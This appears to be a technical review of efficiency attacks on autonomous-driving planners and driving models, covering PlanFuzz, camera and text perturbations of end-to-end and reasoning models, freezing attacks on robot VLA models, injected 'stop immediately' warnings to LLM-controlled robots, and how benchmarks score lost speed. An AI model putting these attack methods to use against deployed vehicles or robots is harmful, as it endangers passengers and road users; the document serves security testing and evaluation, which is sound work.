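The code starts with the full width of the lane. It then adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to the near side of each stationary object it finds to the left or right. If a buffer reaches across the lane line, the code subtracts the overlap from the drivable width. It then compares the remaining width with the width of the car, which is 2.11 metres by default.

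Wan and colleagues give 2.7 metres as the minimum width of an urban lane. With an object just outside each edge of such a lane, the calculation is

$$2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9 < 2.11.$$

Apollo treats the lane as blocked, although nothing is in it and the car would fit with 59 centimetres to spare. If the road has no other lane, the car stops permanently.

The design defect is a fixed buffer that ignores the circumstances. Under this rule, the planner can only drive on or treat the road as closed, even where it might be sensible to slow down, such as between two boxes in a narrow lane. For a car of width $w$ and a buffer $b$ on each side, an empty lane can count as blocked if it is narrower than $w + 2b$, which an engineer can calculate before running any simulation. This threshold is 2.91 metres for Apollo. Autoware's planner had a buffer of 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues calculated that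 the problem could affect single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide.

In a simulated drive, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before the boxes. The researchers waited about half an hour, then read the code and confirmed that the car would never move. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, illustrates the same flaw on a simulated motorway exit, where another vehicle hits the stopped car from behind.

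The researchers also had a person drive a real car through a car park, along a marked lane 3.5 metres wide, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin as the obstacles. They ran the recorded lidar data through Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. This was an open-loop test, meaning the software did not control the car, so it shows only that real sensor data can trigger the decision to stop.

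### How PlanFuzz searches for overcautious rules

Wan and colleagues found these flaws with PlanFuzz, a fuzzer (a program that tests software by generating large numbers of inputs). Ordinary fuzzers detect crashes or corrupted memory, which are easy to recognize. PlanFuzz has to detect unnecessary stops, and it uses planning invariants to do so.

A planning invariant consists of a driving situation, a set of constraints on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain as long as the constraints hold. When the car is following a lane, for example, stationary objects must be off the road. Other vehicles must follow behind at a safe distance or stay in their own lanes, and pedestrians must stay off the road and not head towards it. If all this is true, the car shouldn't stop:

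$$\bigwedge_{x \in O} C(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Stop}$$

Here $O$ is the set of objects and $C(x)$ is the constraint for an object of that type. For a stationary object, every corner must be more than half the lane's width from the centre of the lane. Wan and colleagues took the norms behind these constraints from sources such as a drivers' handbook, and covered eight situations: single-lane and multi-lane roads, lane changes, using the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, three kinds of junction, and parking.

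The invariants require the car to keep going but don't set a minimum speed. A planner that crept past the boxes at 5 km/h would pass the test. PlanFuzz therefore covers needless stops and abandoned manoeuvres, but not slower cruising. Adding a minimum speed to the invariants would cover that too, though people would disagree more about what the minimum should be than about whether the car should stop for ever.

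PlanFuzz generates scenes by placing objects at random within 80 metres of the car. Stationary objects measure between 0.5 and 2 metres in each dimension. If a new object lands on the road, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted position. If a later change pushes an object into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it across to the other side, which keeps objects from piling up along one edge during the search. It then gives moving objects speeds and paths that obey the constraints. The planner receives the exact position and size of every object, so a perception error can't cause a stop.

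Random placement alone would be slow, because the planner's output doesn't show whether the search is getting close. The car keeps driving in scene after scene and then suddenly stops. PGD guides its search with a gradient, but a planner programmed with if-then rules doesn't have one. PlanFuzz instead analyses the code to find the comparisons that lead to a stop, and measures how close each one is to changing its result.

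In the lane example, the comparison is between the remaining width and the width of the car. With all objects well clear of the lane, the remaining width is 2.7 metres, which is 0.59 metres more than the car needs. Once an object is just outside one edge, the margin is only 0.19 metres. The car still drives on in both scenes, but PlanFuzz can tell that the second is closer to a false stop. For a comparison that directly controls the stop, the measure is

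$$D = \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2}\cdot\frac{\text{Min}_{op}}{\text{Max}_{history}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count how often the comparison led towards the stop and away from it. $\text{Min}_{op}$ is the smallest margin in the current run, and $\text{Max}_{history}$ is the largest in the search so far. If 0.59 is the largest margin and every comparison has led away from the stop, moving one object up to the lane reduces $D$ from 1 to about 0.32. $D$ is also 1 if the program never reaches the comparison, and falls to 0 if every comparison leads to the stop.

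PlanFuzz weights each value by the number of steps between the comparison and the stop, so comparisons with only an indirect influence count for less, and then adds up the weighted values. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenes with the smallest totals, alters and recombines their objects, and repeats until it finds a flaw or goes 100 generations without improvement.

The distance measure and the constraints both save time. On scenes known to lead to a flaw, PlanFuzz needed 46 seconds on average to find it. It took 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 without the step that enforces the constraints. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours. Searching scenes that aren't already known to lead to a flaw would take longer.

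PlanFuzz also requires the planner's source code, so only developers, or auditors with the same access, can use it. A researcher who already knew the code took less than an hour to mark the relevant places in it.

### The nine flaws

Wan and colleagues tested the planners from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They started from 40 kinds of simulated drive, which supplied 28,789 individual planning decisions. (The paper's introduction gives 11,912, but the Autoware drives alone account for 19,113, so the larger figure is probably right.) PlanFuzz found nine distinct flaws:

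| Situation | Planner | Harmless trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | Car following behind | No lane change; may never arrive |
| Passing an obstruction | Apollo | Object in front of the obstructing vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing an obstruction | Apollo | Objects off the road | Permanent stop |
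| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian walking away | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

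Wan and colleagues count eight of the nine as able to prevent the car from arriving, seven of them by stopping it permanently. Both counts include the case of the pedestrian walking away, where a permanent stop is only possible. A stricter count would exclude that case, leaving seven that can prevent arrival, six of them by a permanent stop.

Both versions of Apollo have all seven Apollo flaws. The researchers tested Apollo in all eight situations but Autoware only on lane following, so the table doesn't show that Autoware is the better planner.

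One of the flaws is probably a coding mistake. When Apollo checks whether an object is blocking its view, it doesn't reset its measurements before checking the next object. It can therefore treat two small boxes on opposite sides of the road as one very wide obstacle.

The other eight come from rules that work as written but are too cautious. Some use excessive buffers, and others rely on wrong predictions of what a road user will do. At a four-way stop, for example, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. This includes any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, although even a typical motorway lane extends only 1.8 metres from its centre. A parked bicycle never takes its turn, so Apollo keeps waiting. Apollo has timeouts that should end such a wait, but Wan and colleagues found a way to bypass them.

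The lane-change rule has a similar problem. The rule counts a vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of the vehicle is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. When a car 2.11 metres wide drives in the middle of an adjacent lane 3.5 metres wide, its near side is about 2.44 metres from that centre. Apollo can therefore refuse to change into an empty lane because a car is following it in its current lane.

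An attacker could also combine the two ways of stopping a car by spoofing a sensor to create a phantom where a real object would make the planner overreact. The phantom could be beside the road, so the attacker wouldn't have to place it in the car's path. Zhang and colleagues list this combination among the attacks that researchers have neglected, but they didn't test it. PlanFuzz's results are relevant here too, because a planner that receives the same description of an object will make the same decision whether or not the object is real.

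### Learned planners and later versions

All the planners in the PlanFuzz study followed rules and thresholds set by engineers, with no parts learned from driving examples. Wan and colleagues reported in 2022 that industrial systems generally worked this way and that learned planners were still experimental. Their results don't show whether learned planners have the same flaws.

The planning invariants carry over because they refer only to the scene and to what the car should do. An off-road box shouldn't stop a car, however the planner works. The method of generating objects also carries over. The distance measure doesn't, because it depends on comparisons in the code, but Wan and colleagues suggest a gradient could replace it. With an end-to-end driving model, the tester would also have to put the objects into the camera images or lidar data, and would no longer know whether a stop came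 from a planning error or a perception error.

A learned planner's flaws would also be harder to count. Wan and colleagues treated two flaws as distinct if they came from different branches of the code, but a learned planner doesn't make its decisions in such branches.

Wan and colleagues confirmed that all the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, the latest version at the time. This doesn't establish whether later releases of Apollo or Autoware have them, so anyone using a newer planner should run the invariant tests on that version, starting with its narrowest permitted lane.

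## Testing end-to-end and language-based driving models

An end-to-end driving model has no friction estimate or stop rule to inspect, so the tester has to compare the model's plans and the car's resulting driving with and without the perturbation.

How to get a speed out of the model depends on its output. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe four forms of output:

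| Output | How a tester can get a speed from it |
|---|---|
| Waypoints, which are positions at set future times | Divide the distance between neighbouring points by the time between them |
| Speed and curvature over time | Read the speed directly |
| Steering, throttle and brake | Apply the commands to a simulated vehicle |
| Text, such as an instruction to turn left | Run the software that converts the text into motion |

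A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs actions. Some driving systems use a language model only for slow, high-level decisions and leave the trajectory to a separate planner, which a tester can examine like any other planner. Other models output some of their intermediate results. Interfuser, for example, predicts waypoints, a map of nearby objects and the state of the traffic rules, and a hand-designed safety controller uses all three.

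### An objective for shortening the plan

For a model that outputs waypoints, the attacker can minimize the distance the car plans to cover. The objective below is an illustration and doesn't come from a published attack:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{\Phi} \|p_i - p_{i-1}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p_i - q_{o,i}\| \ge d \;\text{ for all } i, o$$

$p_1$ to $p_\Phi$ are the waypoints the model outputs for the perturbed image $x+\delta$, and $p_0$ is the car's current position. The true position of object $o$ at the time of waypoint $i$ is $q_{o,i}$, and $d$ is the smallest acceptable clearance. The sum measures path length, so a bend doesn't count as lost distance. The constraint excludes perturbations that send the car into an object. PGD can't enforce it directly, but a tester can add a penalty that grows as the clearance falls below $d$.

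Suppose a model plans eight waypoints half a second apart. If they cover 40 metres without the perturbation and 30 metres with it, the planned average speed falls from 10 to 7.5 m/s. The car may lose less speed than this, because it drives only the first part of each plan before the model replans. If the perturbed plan has the car brake only in the last two seconds, the next plan can postpone the braking again. The tester should therefore also report the planned speed over the first second.

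Some planners score a set of candidate trajectories and choose the best. An attacker could slow these planners by raising the score of the slowest safe candidate. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks the scoring step, but to make planners less safe. A single patch designed to work across many scenes raised the DiffusionDrive planner's rate of unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. UniAda, the universal perturbation by Zhang and colleagues, targets both the speed and steering outputs of a model. To slow a car while keeping it in its lane, an attacker would have to lower the speed output without changing the steering.

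### Two falls of 99% with opposite causes

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, while they drove in Carla. Both models combine cameras with lidar, and the attacks changed only the camera images. The route was 1,130 metres long with heavy traffic, and the models made 20 decisions per second. The researchers simulated three attacks:

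- Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabilizer, which blurs the picture.
- ESIA (electromagnetic signal injection attack) interferes with the camera's circuits and puts coloured strips across the picture.
- SNAL (Steal Now, Attack Later) adds ghost objects through small changes to the pixels.

The attacker couldn't query the driving models or see inside them, and the attacks didn't aim for any particular outcome. The researchers applied each attack to every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, and varied the strength of ESIA and SNAL. This gave 18 attacked runs for each model.

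Sahu and colleagues report that driving scores fell by up to 99%. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences, so it falls both when a car crashes and when it stops. Transfuser lost more than 99% of its score in two runs:

| Transfuser run | Score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
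| No attack | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Finished |
| Poltergeist, every frame | 0.13 | 64.8% | 11 | 3 | Blocked |
| Strong ESIA, every frame | 0.26 | 0.26% | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Medium ESIA, every frame | 69.9 | 69.9% | 0 | 0 | Out of time |

Under Poltergeist, the score would have been about 65 if only the unfinished route had counted, but penalties for collisions and red lights removed nearly all of that. Under strong ESIA, the whole loss came from the car getting no further than about 3 metres. The test counts a car as blocked after three minutes.

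It is unclear why the car stopped there. Sahu and colleagues write that under this attack the car left its lane and an obstacle eventually blocked it, but their table lists no collision and no driving outside the lane. If the road ahead was clear, the car stopped needlessly, which ended the trip. A log of the throttle, the brake and nearby objects would show why it stopped. The run under medium ESIA looks more like slow driving, since the car ran out of time without committing any offence.

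Across both models, 30 of the 36 attacked runs finished the route. Four of the other six ended blocked and two ran out of time. Only the two ESIA runs in the table had no collisions. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from collisions and traffic offences. The study doesn't report speeds or travel times, so it is unknown how much the attacks slowed the cars that finished.

The Interfuser results show that a single run establishes little. Without an attack, Interfuser ran out of time after 74% of the route, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to slow driving and unnecessary precautionary stops. Interfuser reached the end in 16 of its 18 attacked runs. The perturbations may have made it less cautious, or the one run without an attack may have been unlucky. Sahu and colleagues note that the simulator has some randomness and that a small change in one control command can alter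 the traffic around the car, but they list only one result per setting. The strength of the attack also doesn't predict the result well. Under strong ESIA, Transfuser scored 100 when the attack hit every fourth frame, but had three collisions when it hit every eleventh.

### The AD² detector

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, which gives the study its name. It uses only the camera images and needs no access to the driving model. It takes two consecutive frames from each of three cameras with overlapping views. A small neural network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One module then compares the three views, another compares the earlier frames with the later ones, and a final layer labels the current images as clean or as one of the three attacks.

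The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. An earlier detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters. The test used a different route from training but the same three attacks. Two other methods, which look for differences from clean images without learning specific attacks, detected the blur but couldn't tell ESIA or SNAL images from clean ones. An unfamiliar attack might therefore get past the detector too. Sahu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector.

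The test was also too small to rule out frequent false alarms. The detector raised none on 1,780 clean samples, but by a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm with a safe halt. This makes sense if the attack would otherwise cause a crash, but if the attacker wants the car to stop, halting achieves the attacker's goal. False alarms would also stop cars that are not under attack.

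### Corrupted text on NVIDIA's driving models

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. It left the images unchanged and corrupted the models' text input by changing capitals, scrambling words or altering characters, while keeping the meaning the same. Faulty speech recognition could cause similar errors without an attacker.

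In the open-loop test, they tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes and counted a success if any version worked. In the closed-loop test, they used 50 simulated scenes and one random corruption at each step, with no search for a good one. The success rates were:

| Effect | Alpamayo 1, open-loop | Alpamayo 1.5, open-loop | Alpamayo 1, closed-loop | Alpamayo 1.5, closed-loop |
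|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changed in content | 76–89% | 42–63% | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Path changed | 34% | 12% | 72% | 48% |
| Reasoning became much longer | 25% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| Reasoning disappeared | 5% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The open-loop and closed-loop figures aren't directly comparable because the tests use different thresholds. To meet the threshold, reasoning had to double in length in the open-loop test, but only had to be 25% longer for four steps in a row in the closed-loop test.

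Teymoorianfard and colleagues call longer reasoning a "slowdown" and missing reasoning "denial of service", but neither term describes the car's motion. A car can drive at full speed while its model generates a long explanation. When the reasoning is missing, the model evidently still outputs a path, since the researchers calculated collision rates for those cases.

The driving outcomes they report are collisions, near-encounters and time to collision in the open-loop test, and collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong lane in the closed-loop test. They don't include speed. But some slow driving may be counted as changed paths, because the closed-loop test compares the car's position with a reference position at the same moment and counts an extra error of more than half a metre. A car that should be driving at 10 m/s but drives 5% slower falls half a metre behind every second.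 After just over a second, it would count as having changed its path, even if it was in the middle of its lane. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the distance behind and the distance to the side separately.

If a model writes that it will slow down for the vehicle ahead, the tester still has to measure its speed to check whether it does. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the written reasoning and changes in the path. For Alpamayo 1, corrupted text changed the stated plan in 83% of scenes, but the collision rate in those scenes was slightly lower than with clean text.

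A simple filter reduced the attacks' success rate for changing the reasoning as a whole from 84% to 43%. The filter converts the text to lower case, removes stray characters and corrects words against a small vocabulary.

### When slow reasoning becomes slow driving

Longer reasoning takes more time, and Alpamayo 1's delay grew in proportion to the length of its reasoning. Whether the delay slows the car depends on what the car does while it waits.

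As in the SlowTrack experiments, a car that keeps moving on old information is more likely to crash than to slow down. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this by adding a delay to an end-to-end model. With a delay of up to 100 milliseconds, the model completed at least 92% of its routes. With 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8%, and the collision rate was 83% to 100%.

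If a car stops when its last command runs out, a slow model makes the car slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose language models drove a real Toyota Corolla by issuing commands that each lasted a limited time. OpenAI's Astra took a median of 4.9 seconds to issue a motion command, and Anthropic's Fable took 22.2 seconds. Fable never replaced a command that was still running, and its driving was stop-and-go. These delays occurred without an attack, and an attacker who could lengthen the models' reasoning could lengthen the stops.

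In some simulators, a model's delay has no effect on its driving. In the experiment by Sahu and colleagues, Carla paused until the model produced its output before simulating the next time step, so a model that took a minute over each decision would have driven as well as a fast one.

Studies of slow reasoning therefore also need to measure the car's motion. *VidDoS* (2026) uses a visual pattern to make a video-language model produce very long answers while processing a driving video. The study compares the accumulated delay with the time a human driver needs to take over, which doesn't show whether the car would slow down.

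### Freezing attacks on robots

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action models to make them do nothing. The models control robot arms, and the tests used simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a scale.

These models write their actions as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Each has a token that leads to inaction, either by ending the sequence of actions or by commanding no movement. The attacker changes the camera image to make this token more likely. Because the attacker doesn't know what instruction the user will give, the method alternates between two steps:

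1. Replace words in a set of sample instructions with synonyms that make freezing less likely.
2. Adjust the image so that the model freezes even when it receives these harder instructions.

The attack froze the three models on 73%, 95% and 60% of images (76% on average) with changes of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255. Standard PGD, which used only one instruction, froze them on 20%, 17% and 2.5%. Random noise of the same size had no effect on two of the models but froze the third, OpenVLA, on 8% of images. The attack almost never worked with changes of only 1 level.

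The attacker needs white-box access, and the success rates don't carry over to cars. A driving model that outputs actions as tokens might have a similar weakness, but one that calculates waypoints has no single token to trigger. The physical result could also differ, because a robot arm that receives no command stays where it is, while a car at 50 km/h keeps rolling unless another part of the system brakes.

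*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) shows that robots can also be stopped by injecting safety warnings of one to five tokens, such as "stop immediately", into their audio channel. The attack shares its name with the planner attack by Wan and colleagues, but it exploits a language model's training to obey safety warnings. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that up to 98.3% of attempts caused a hard stop. Instructing the model to be more sceptical reduced hard stops, but some robots then got stuck repeatedly acknowledging the warnings. The strongest such defence also kept the robot from reacting to real hazards.

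### Driving studies that measure braking

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of lost speed, although the system it tests isn't end-to-end. It studies vehicles that share sensor data with each other. The attacker falsifies the shared data so that a vehicle in the next lane appears to be in the victim's lane. In closed-loop Carla tests, the victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads. It lost 11.7 km/h on average, or 52% of its speed, within a second. In the worst case, it slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h.

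The same study also shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane to suppress braking, which delayed the decision to brake in 4 of 10 cases. False braking succeeded more often, which fits the idea that slowing a car is easier than keeping it from slowing, but the samples are too small to confirm it. The speed figures cover the moment of braking and don't show how much later the car would have arrived.

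*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) changes the appearance of another vehicle so that the victim vehicle's estimate of its position drifts from frame to frame. In one case, the other vehicle was about to turn right, but the victim's system placed it up to 1.16 metres from its true position and predicted that it would move left. The victim's planner abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre. In another case, the victim braked hard.

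No published study seems to have attacked an end-to-end driving model to slow the vehicle and then measured the speed lost in a closed-loop test. Researchers usually attack these models to cause dangerous behaviour, such as the abrupt acceleration and wrong steering described in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### A paired test for lost speed

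The following procedure would fill this gap in a simulator. It combines controls from the studies above with a direct measurement of speed.

1. Choose routes that the model reliably completes at a normal speed without an attack. A model that already runs out of time makes a poor baseline.
2. Run the model with and without the attack from the same starting position, in the same weather and with the same random seed for the traffic. Repeat the pair with several other seeds.
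3. For each seed, add a run with random noise of the same size on the same frames. For a text attack, use random corruptions that nobody has selected for their effect.
4. Repeat some of the runs without an attack using identical settings. Any difference between them comes from the simulator or from randomness in the model.
5. Make the simulator wait for the model's answers, so that computing time can't affect the result. Then repeat the test in real time to see what the delay adds.
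6. Record speed at each point on the route, travel time and time spent standing still. Record collisions and traffic offences separately, and mark every run with a collision, because a crashed car is slow too.
7. Report the share of runs that never finished. Leaving them out of the average travel time without saying so would hide the most successful attacks.

The same seed doesn't keep a pair of runs identical, since other traffic reacts as soon as the attacked car brakes. This is why one pair isn't enough. For runs that finish without a collision, the average delay caused by the attack beyond the effect of noise is

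$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(T_s^{\text{attack}} - T_s^{\text{noise}}\right)$$

where $T_s$ is the travel time with seed $s$ and $n$ is the number of seeds. If the differences vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, 16 seeds give an uncertainty of about 5 seconds either way. Detecting a delay of 3 seconds would take about 45 seeds.

Tests of search-based text attacks need one more control. An attacker who tries 100 corrupted versions of a prompt gives the model 100 chances to change its answer by accident. The tester should also submit the clean prompt 100 times and count how often the planned speed falls by as much as it did under the attack.

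## Scoring the lost speed: what driving benchmarks record and miss

A paired test gives speeds and trip times, but most published results for driving models are benchmark scores, and how much of a slowdown a score reflects depends on its formula. For example, a car might normally cover a 150-metre route at 8 m/s, the same speed as the traffic around it. Under attack, it drives at 4 m/s and takes 38 seconds instead of 19, but it hits nothing and breaks no traffic rule.

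### Safety measures and route completion

The car's collision rate and off-road rate stay at zero. Its time-to-collision, the time it would take to hit the object ahead if neither changed speed, improves. A stationary lorry 40 metres ahead is 5 seconds away at 8 m/s and 10 seconds away at 4 m/s.

Slow driving can improve the rest of a model's results too. The first version of the CARLA Leaderboard, Carla's public ranking, had no penalty for low speed. According to *SimLingo* (2025), a paper on a vision-language-action model, most models therefore drove very slowly, which made it much easier to react to other road users.

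Route completion stays at 100% unless the car stops for good or runs out of time. If a test allows one and a half times the normal trip time, a car driving at half speed would cover 75% of the route, but a car that lost up to a third of its speed would still finish.

### The CARLA driving score

The Leaderboard's main measure is the driving score. For route $i$ it is

$$\text{DS}_i = R_i \, P_i$$

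where $R_i$ is the route completion in per cent and $P_i$ is a penalty factor that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies the factor by a coefficient:

$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with a sum:

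$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

The coefficients $c_j$ for the same three infractions are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4.

Both versions penalize slow driving. After each quarter of the route, the Leaderboard compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles. The penalty depends on the shortfall, with a worst-case coefficient of 0.7 in version 2.0 and 0.4 in version 2.1. A car that received the full penalty four times would score $100 \times 0.7^4 = 24$ in version 2.0 and $100/(1+4\times0.4) = 38$ in version 2.1, so the half-speed car can't score less than that. The criteria don't specify how the penalty grows with the shortfall. If it grew in proportion, the half-speed car would score 52 in version 2.0 and 56 in version 2.1.

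The CARLA score therefore reflects slower cruising, but it penalizes needless stops less. A car counts as blocked only after three minutes, so one that stands still for 170 seconds and then drives on still completes its route. If the delay affects only one quarter of the route, the car loses at most 30 points.

On long routes, the score is already so low that an attack can't reduce it by much. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants to version 2 scored below 10 out of 100 on official routes of 7 to 10 kilometres. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.4 for the model TransFuser++ on 20 long routes. An attack that halved this average would lower it by about two points.

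An attack that ends the trip early can even raise the score. Suppose a car hits two vehicles in each half of its route. Under CARLA's version 2.0 formula, it scores 13 if it finishes and 18 if it stops halfway. CARLA changed the formula because participants could gain by stopping early, and under version 2.1 the same car scores 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping. Stopping early can still raise the score under the new formula, though. If the car hits nothing in the first half and two vehicles in the second, it scores 50 for stopping halfway and 42 for finishing.

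Besides the score, the Leaderboard's result files list the route length and the trip's duration in simulated seconds, so a tester can calculate the average speed. In CARLA's sample file, a car covers 25.4% of a 531-metre route in 85.55 seconds, which is 1.6 m/s, or roughly walking pace. The file lists no minimum-speed infraction. Its numbers may be only illustrative, since the penalty factor matches neither formula, but the file shows where to find the data.

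### Bench2Drive and its separate efficiency measure

Bench2Drive also runs in Carla. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one traffic situation, such as a car cutting in. Its two main measures are

$$\text{Success rate} = \frac{n_{\text{success}}}{n_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \text{Driving score} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{total}}}\sum_i R_i \prod_j p_{i,j}$$

where a successful route is one that the car completes within the allotted time and without an infraction. The driving score resembles the one in Leaderboard 2.0, but it leaves out the minimum-speed penalty, as both *SimLingo* and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) point out. The half-speed car scores 100 and counts as a success, provided it arrives in time.

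Speed goes into a separate measure called efficiency, which compares the car with surrounding traffic at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints:

$$E = \frac{100}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{v_k}{u_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the car's speed at checkpoint $k$ and $u_k$ is the speed of the traffic. An efficiency above 100 means the car is faster than the traffic (*Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). The half-speed car's efficiency falls from 100 to 50. The June 2024 version of Jia and colleagues' paper lists only the success rate and the driving score, so early results may lack an efficiency figure.

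Efficiency falls when a car cruises more slowly, but a single value can't show whether the car is slower than it should be. In a comparison in *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), SimLingo has an efficiency of 259. At half speed it would have about 130, still slightly more than UniAD-Base has without an attack. Traffic can also distort the score, because if the slowed car holds up the vehicles behind it, $u_k$ falls along with $v_k$ and the score misses part of the slowdown.

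Needless stops barely affect the efficiency score because the checkpoints are spaced by distance. A single stop, however long, changes only one or two of the 20 readings. If one reading falls from 100 to 0, the average falls to 95. Yet a one-minute stop would lengthen the 19-second trip to 79 seconds.

Earlier results give an idea of how much the slow-driving penalty matters. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe two protocols for scoring the Bench2Drive routes. The CARLA protocol includes the penalty. The Bench2Drive protocol leaves it out and also relaxes the time limit. Several older models have scores under both:

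| Model | Efficiency | Score, CARLA protocol | Score, Bench2Drive protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 54 | 23.6 | 40.7 | +17 |
| ThinkTwice | 69 | 39.9 | 62.4 | +23 |
| DriveAdapter | 70 | 42.9 | 64.2 | +21 |
| TCP-traj | 77 | 36.8 | 59.9 | +23 |
| UniAD-Base | 129 | 37.7 | 45.8 | +8 |
| VAD | 158 | 39.4 | 42.4 | +3 |

The four models that are slower than traffic gain 17 to 23 points under the more lenient protocol, while the two faster ones gain 3 and 8. ThinkTwice and VAD are level under one protocol but 20 points apart under the other. The figures come from different papers, and the looser time limit probably explains part of the gain, but the pattern suggests slow driving lowers a model's score far less under the Bench2Drive protocol. A tester should therefore state the protocol and never compare an attacked run under one with a baseline under the other.

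### Progress in NAVSIM and nuPlan

NAVSIM scores a single planned trajectory of 4 seconds without letting the car drive. Wang and colleagues give its composite, the PDM score, as

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,C+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time-to-collision, $C$ for comfort and EP for ego progress, which is how far the car gets. If the baseline plan has full marks for everything and the attack halves its progress mark, the score falls to

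$$\frac{5+2+2.5}{12} = 0.79.$$

This loss is noticeable, because the PDM scores of the eight models in Wang and colleagues' comparison range only from 0.83 to 0.94. A 7% loss of progress would lower the score by only 0.03, no more than the gap between some neighbouring models. A stationary plan would still score 0.58 if it got full marks for time-to-collision and comfort, because progress accounts for only five twelfths of the score. NAVSIM's extended score adds other weighted terms, which further reduce the weight of progress, so the half-speed plan gets 0.84 and the stationary one 0.69.

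NAVSIM replays recorded traffic regardless of what the tested car does, and its collision term counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. If the car stops needlessly and is hit from behind, the score may not reflect it.

The older benchmark nuPlan can run closed-loop, but Jia and colleagues note that it represents the scene as boxes and doesn't simulate sensors, so it suits tests of a planner's reactions but not tests of attacks on camera images. The weights usually quoted for its closed-loop score are 5 for progress, 5 for time-to-collision, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. The score drops to zero if the car covers less than a fifth of the distance the recorded human driver covered. With these figures, the half-speed car would score 0.84 and a stationary car would score 0. Testers should check the weights in the version they run.

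For the half-speed car, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Without attack | At half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and off-road driving | 0 | 0 |
| Time to reach a stationary object 40 m ahead | 5 s | 10 s |
| Route completion | 100% | 100% |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 100 | 100 |
| Bench2Drive efficiency | 100 | 50 |
| CARLA 2.0 driving score | 100 | 24 or more |
| CARLA 2.1 driving score | 100 | 38 or more |
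| NAVSIM PDM score | 1 | 0.79 |
| NAVSIM extended score | 1 | 0.84 |
| nuPlan score, usual weights | 1 | 0.84 |
| Trip time | 19 s | 38 s |

Among standard metrics, the CARLA score, NAVSIM and nuPlan register part of the slowdown caused by an efficiency attack. Pure safety measures miss it, and so does the Bench2Drive driving score unless the car runs out of time.

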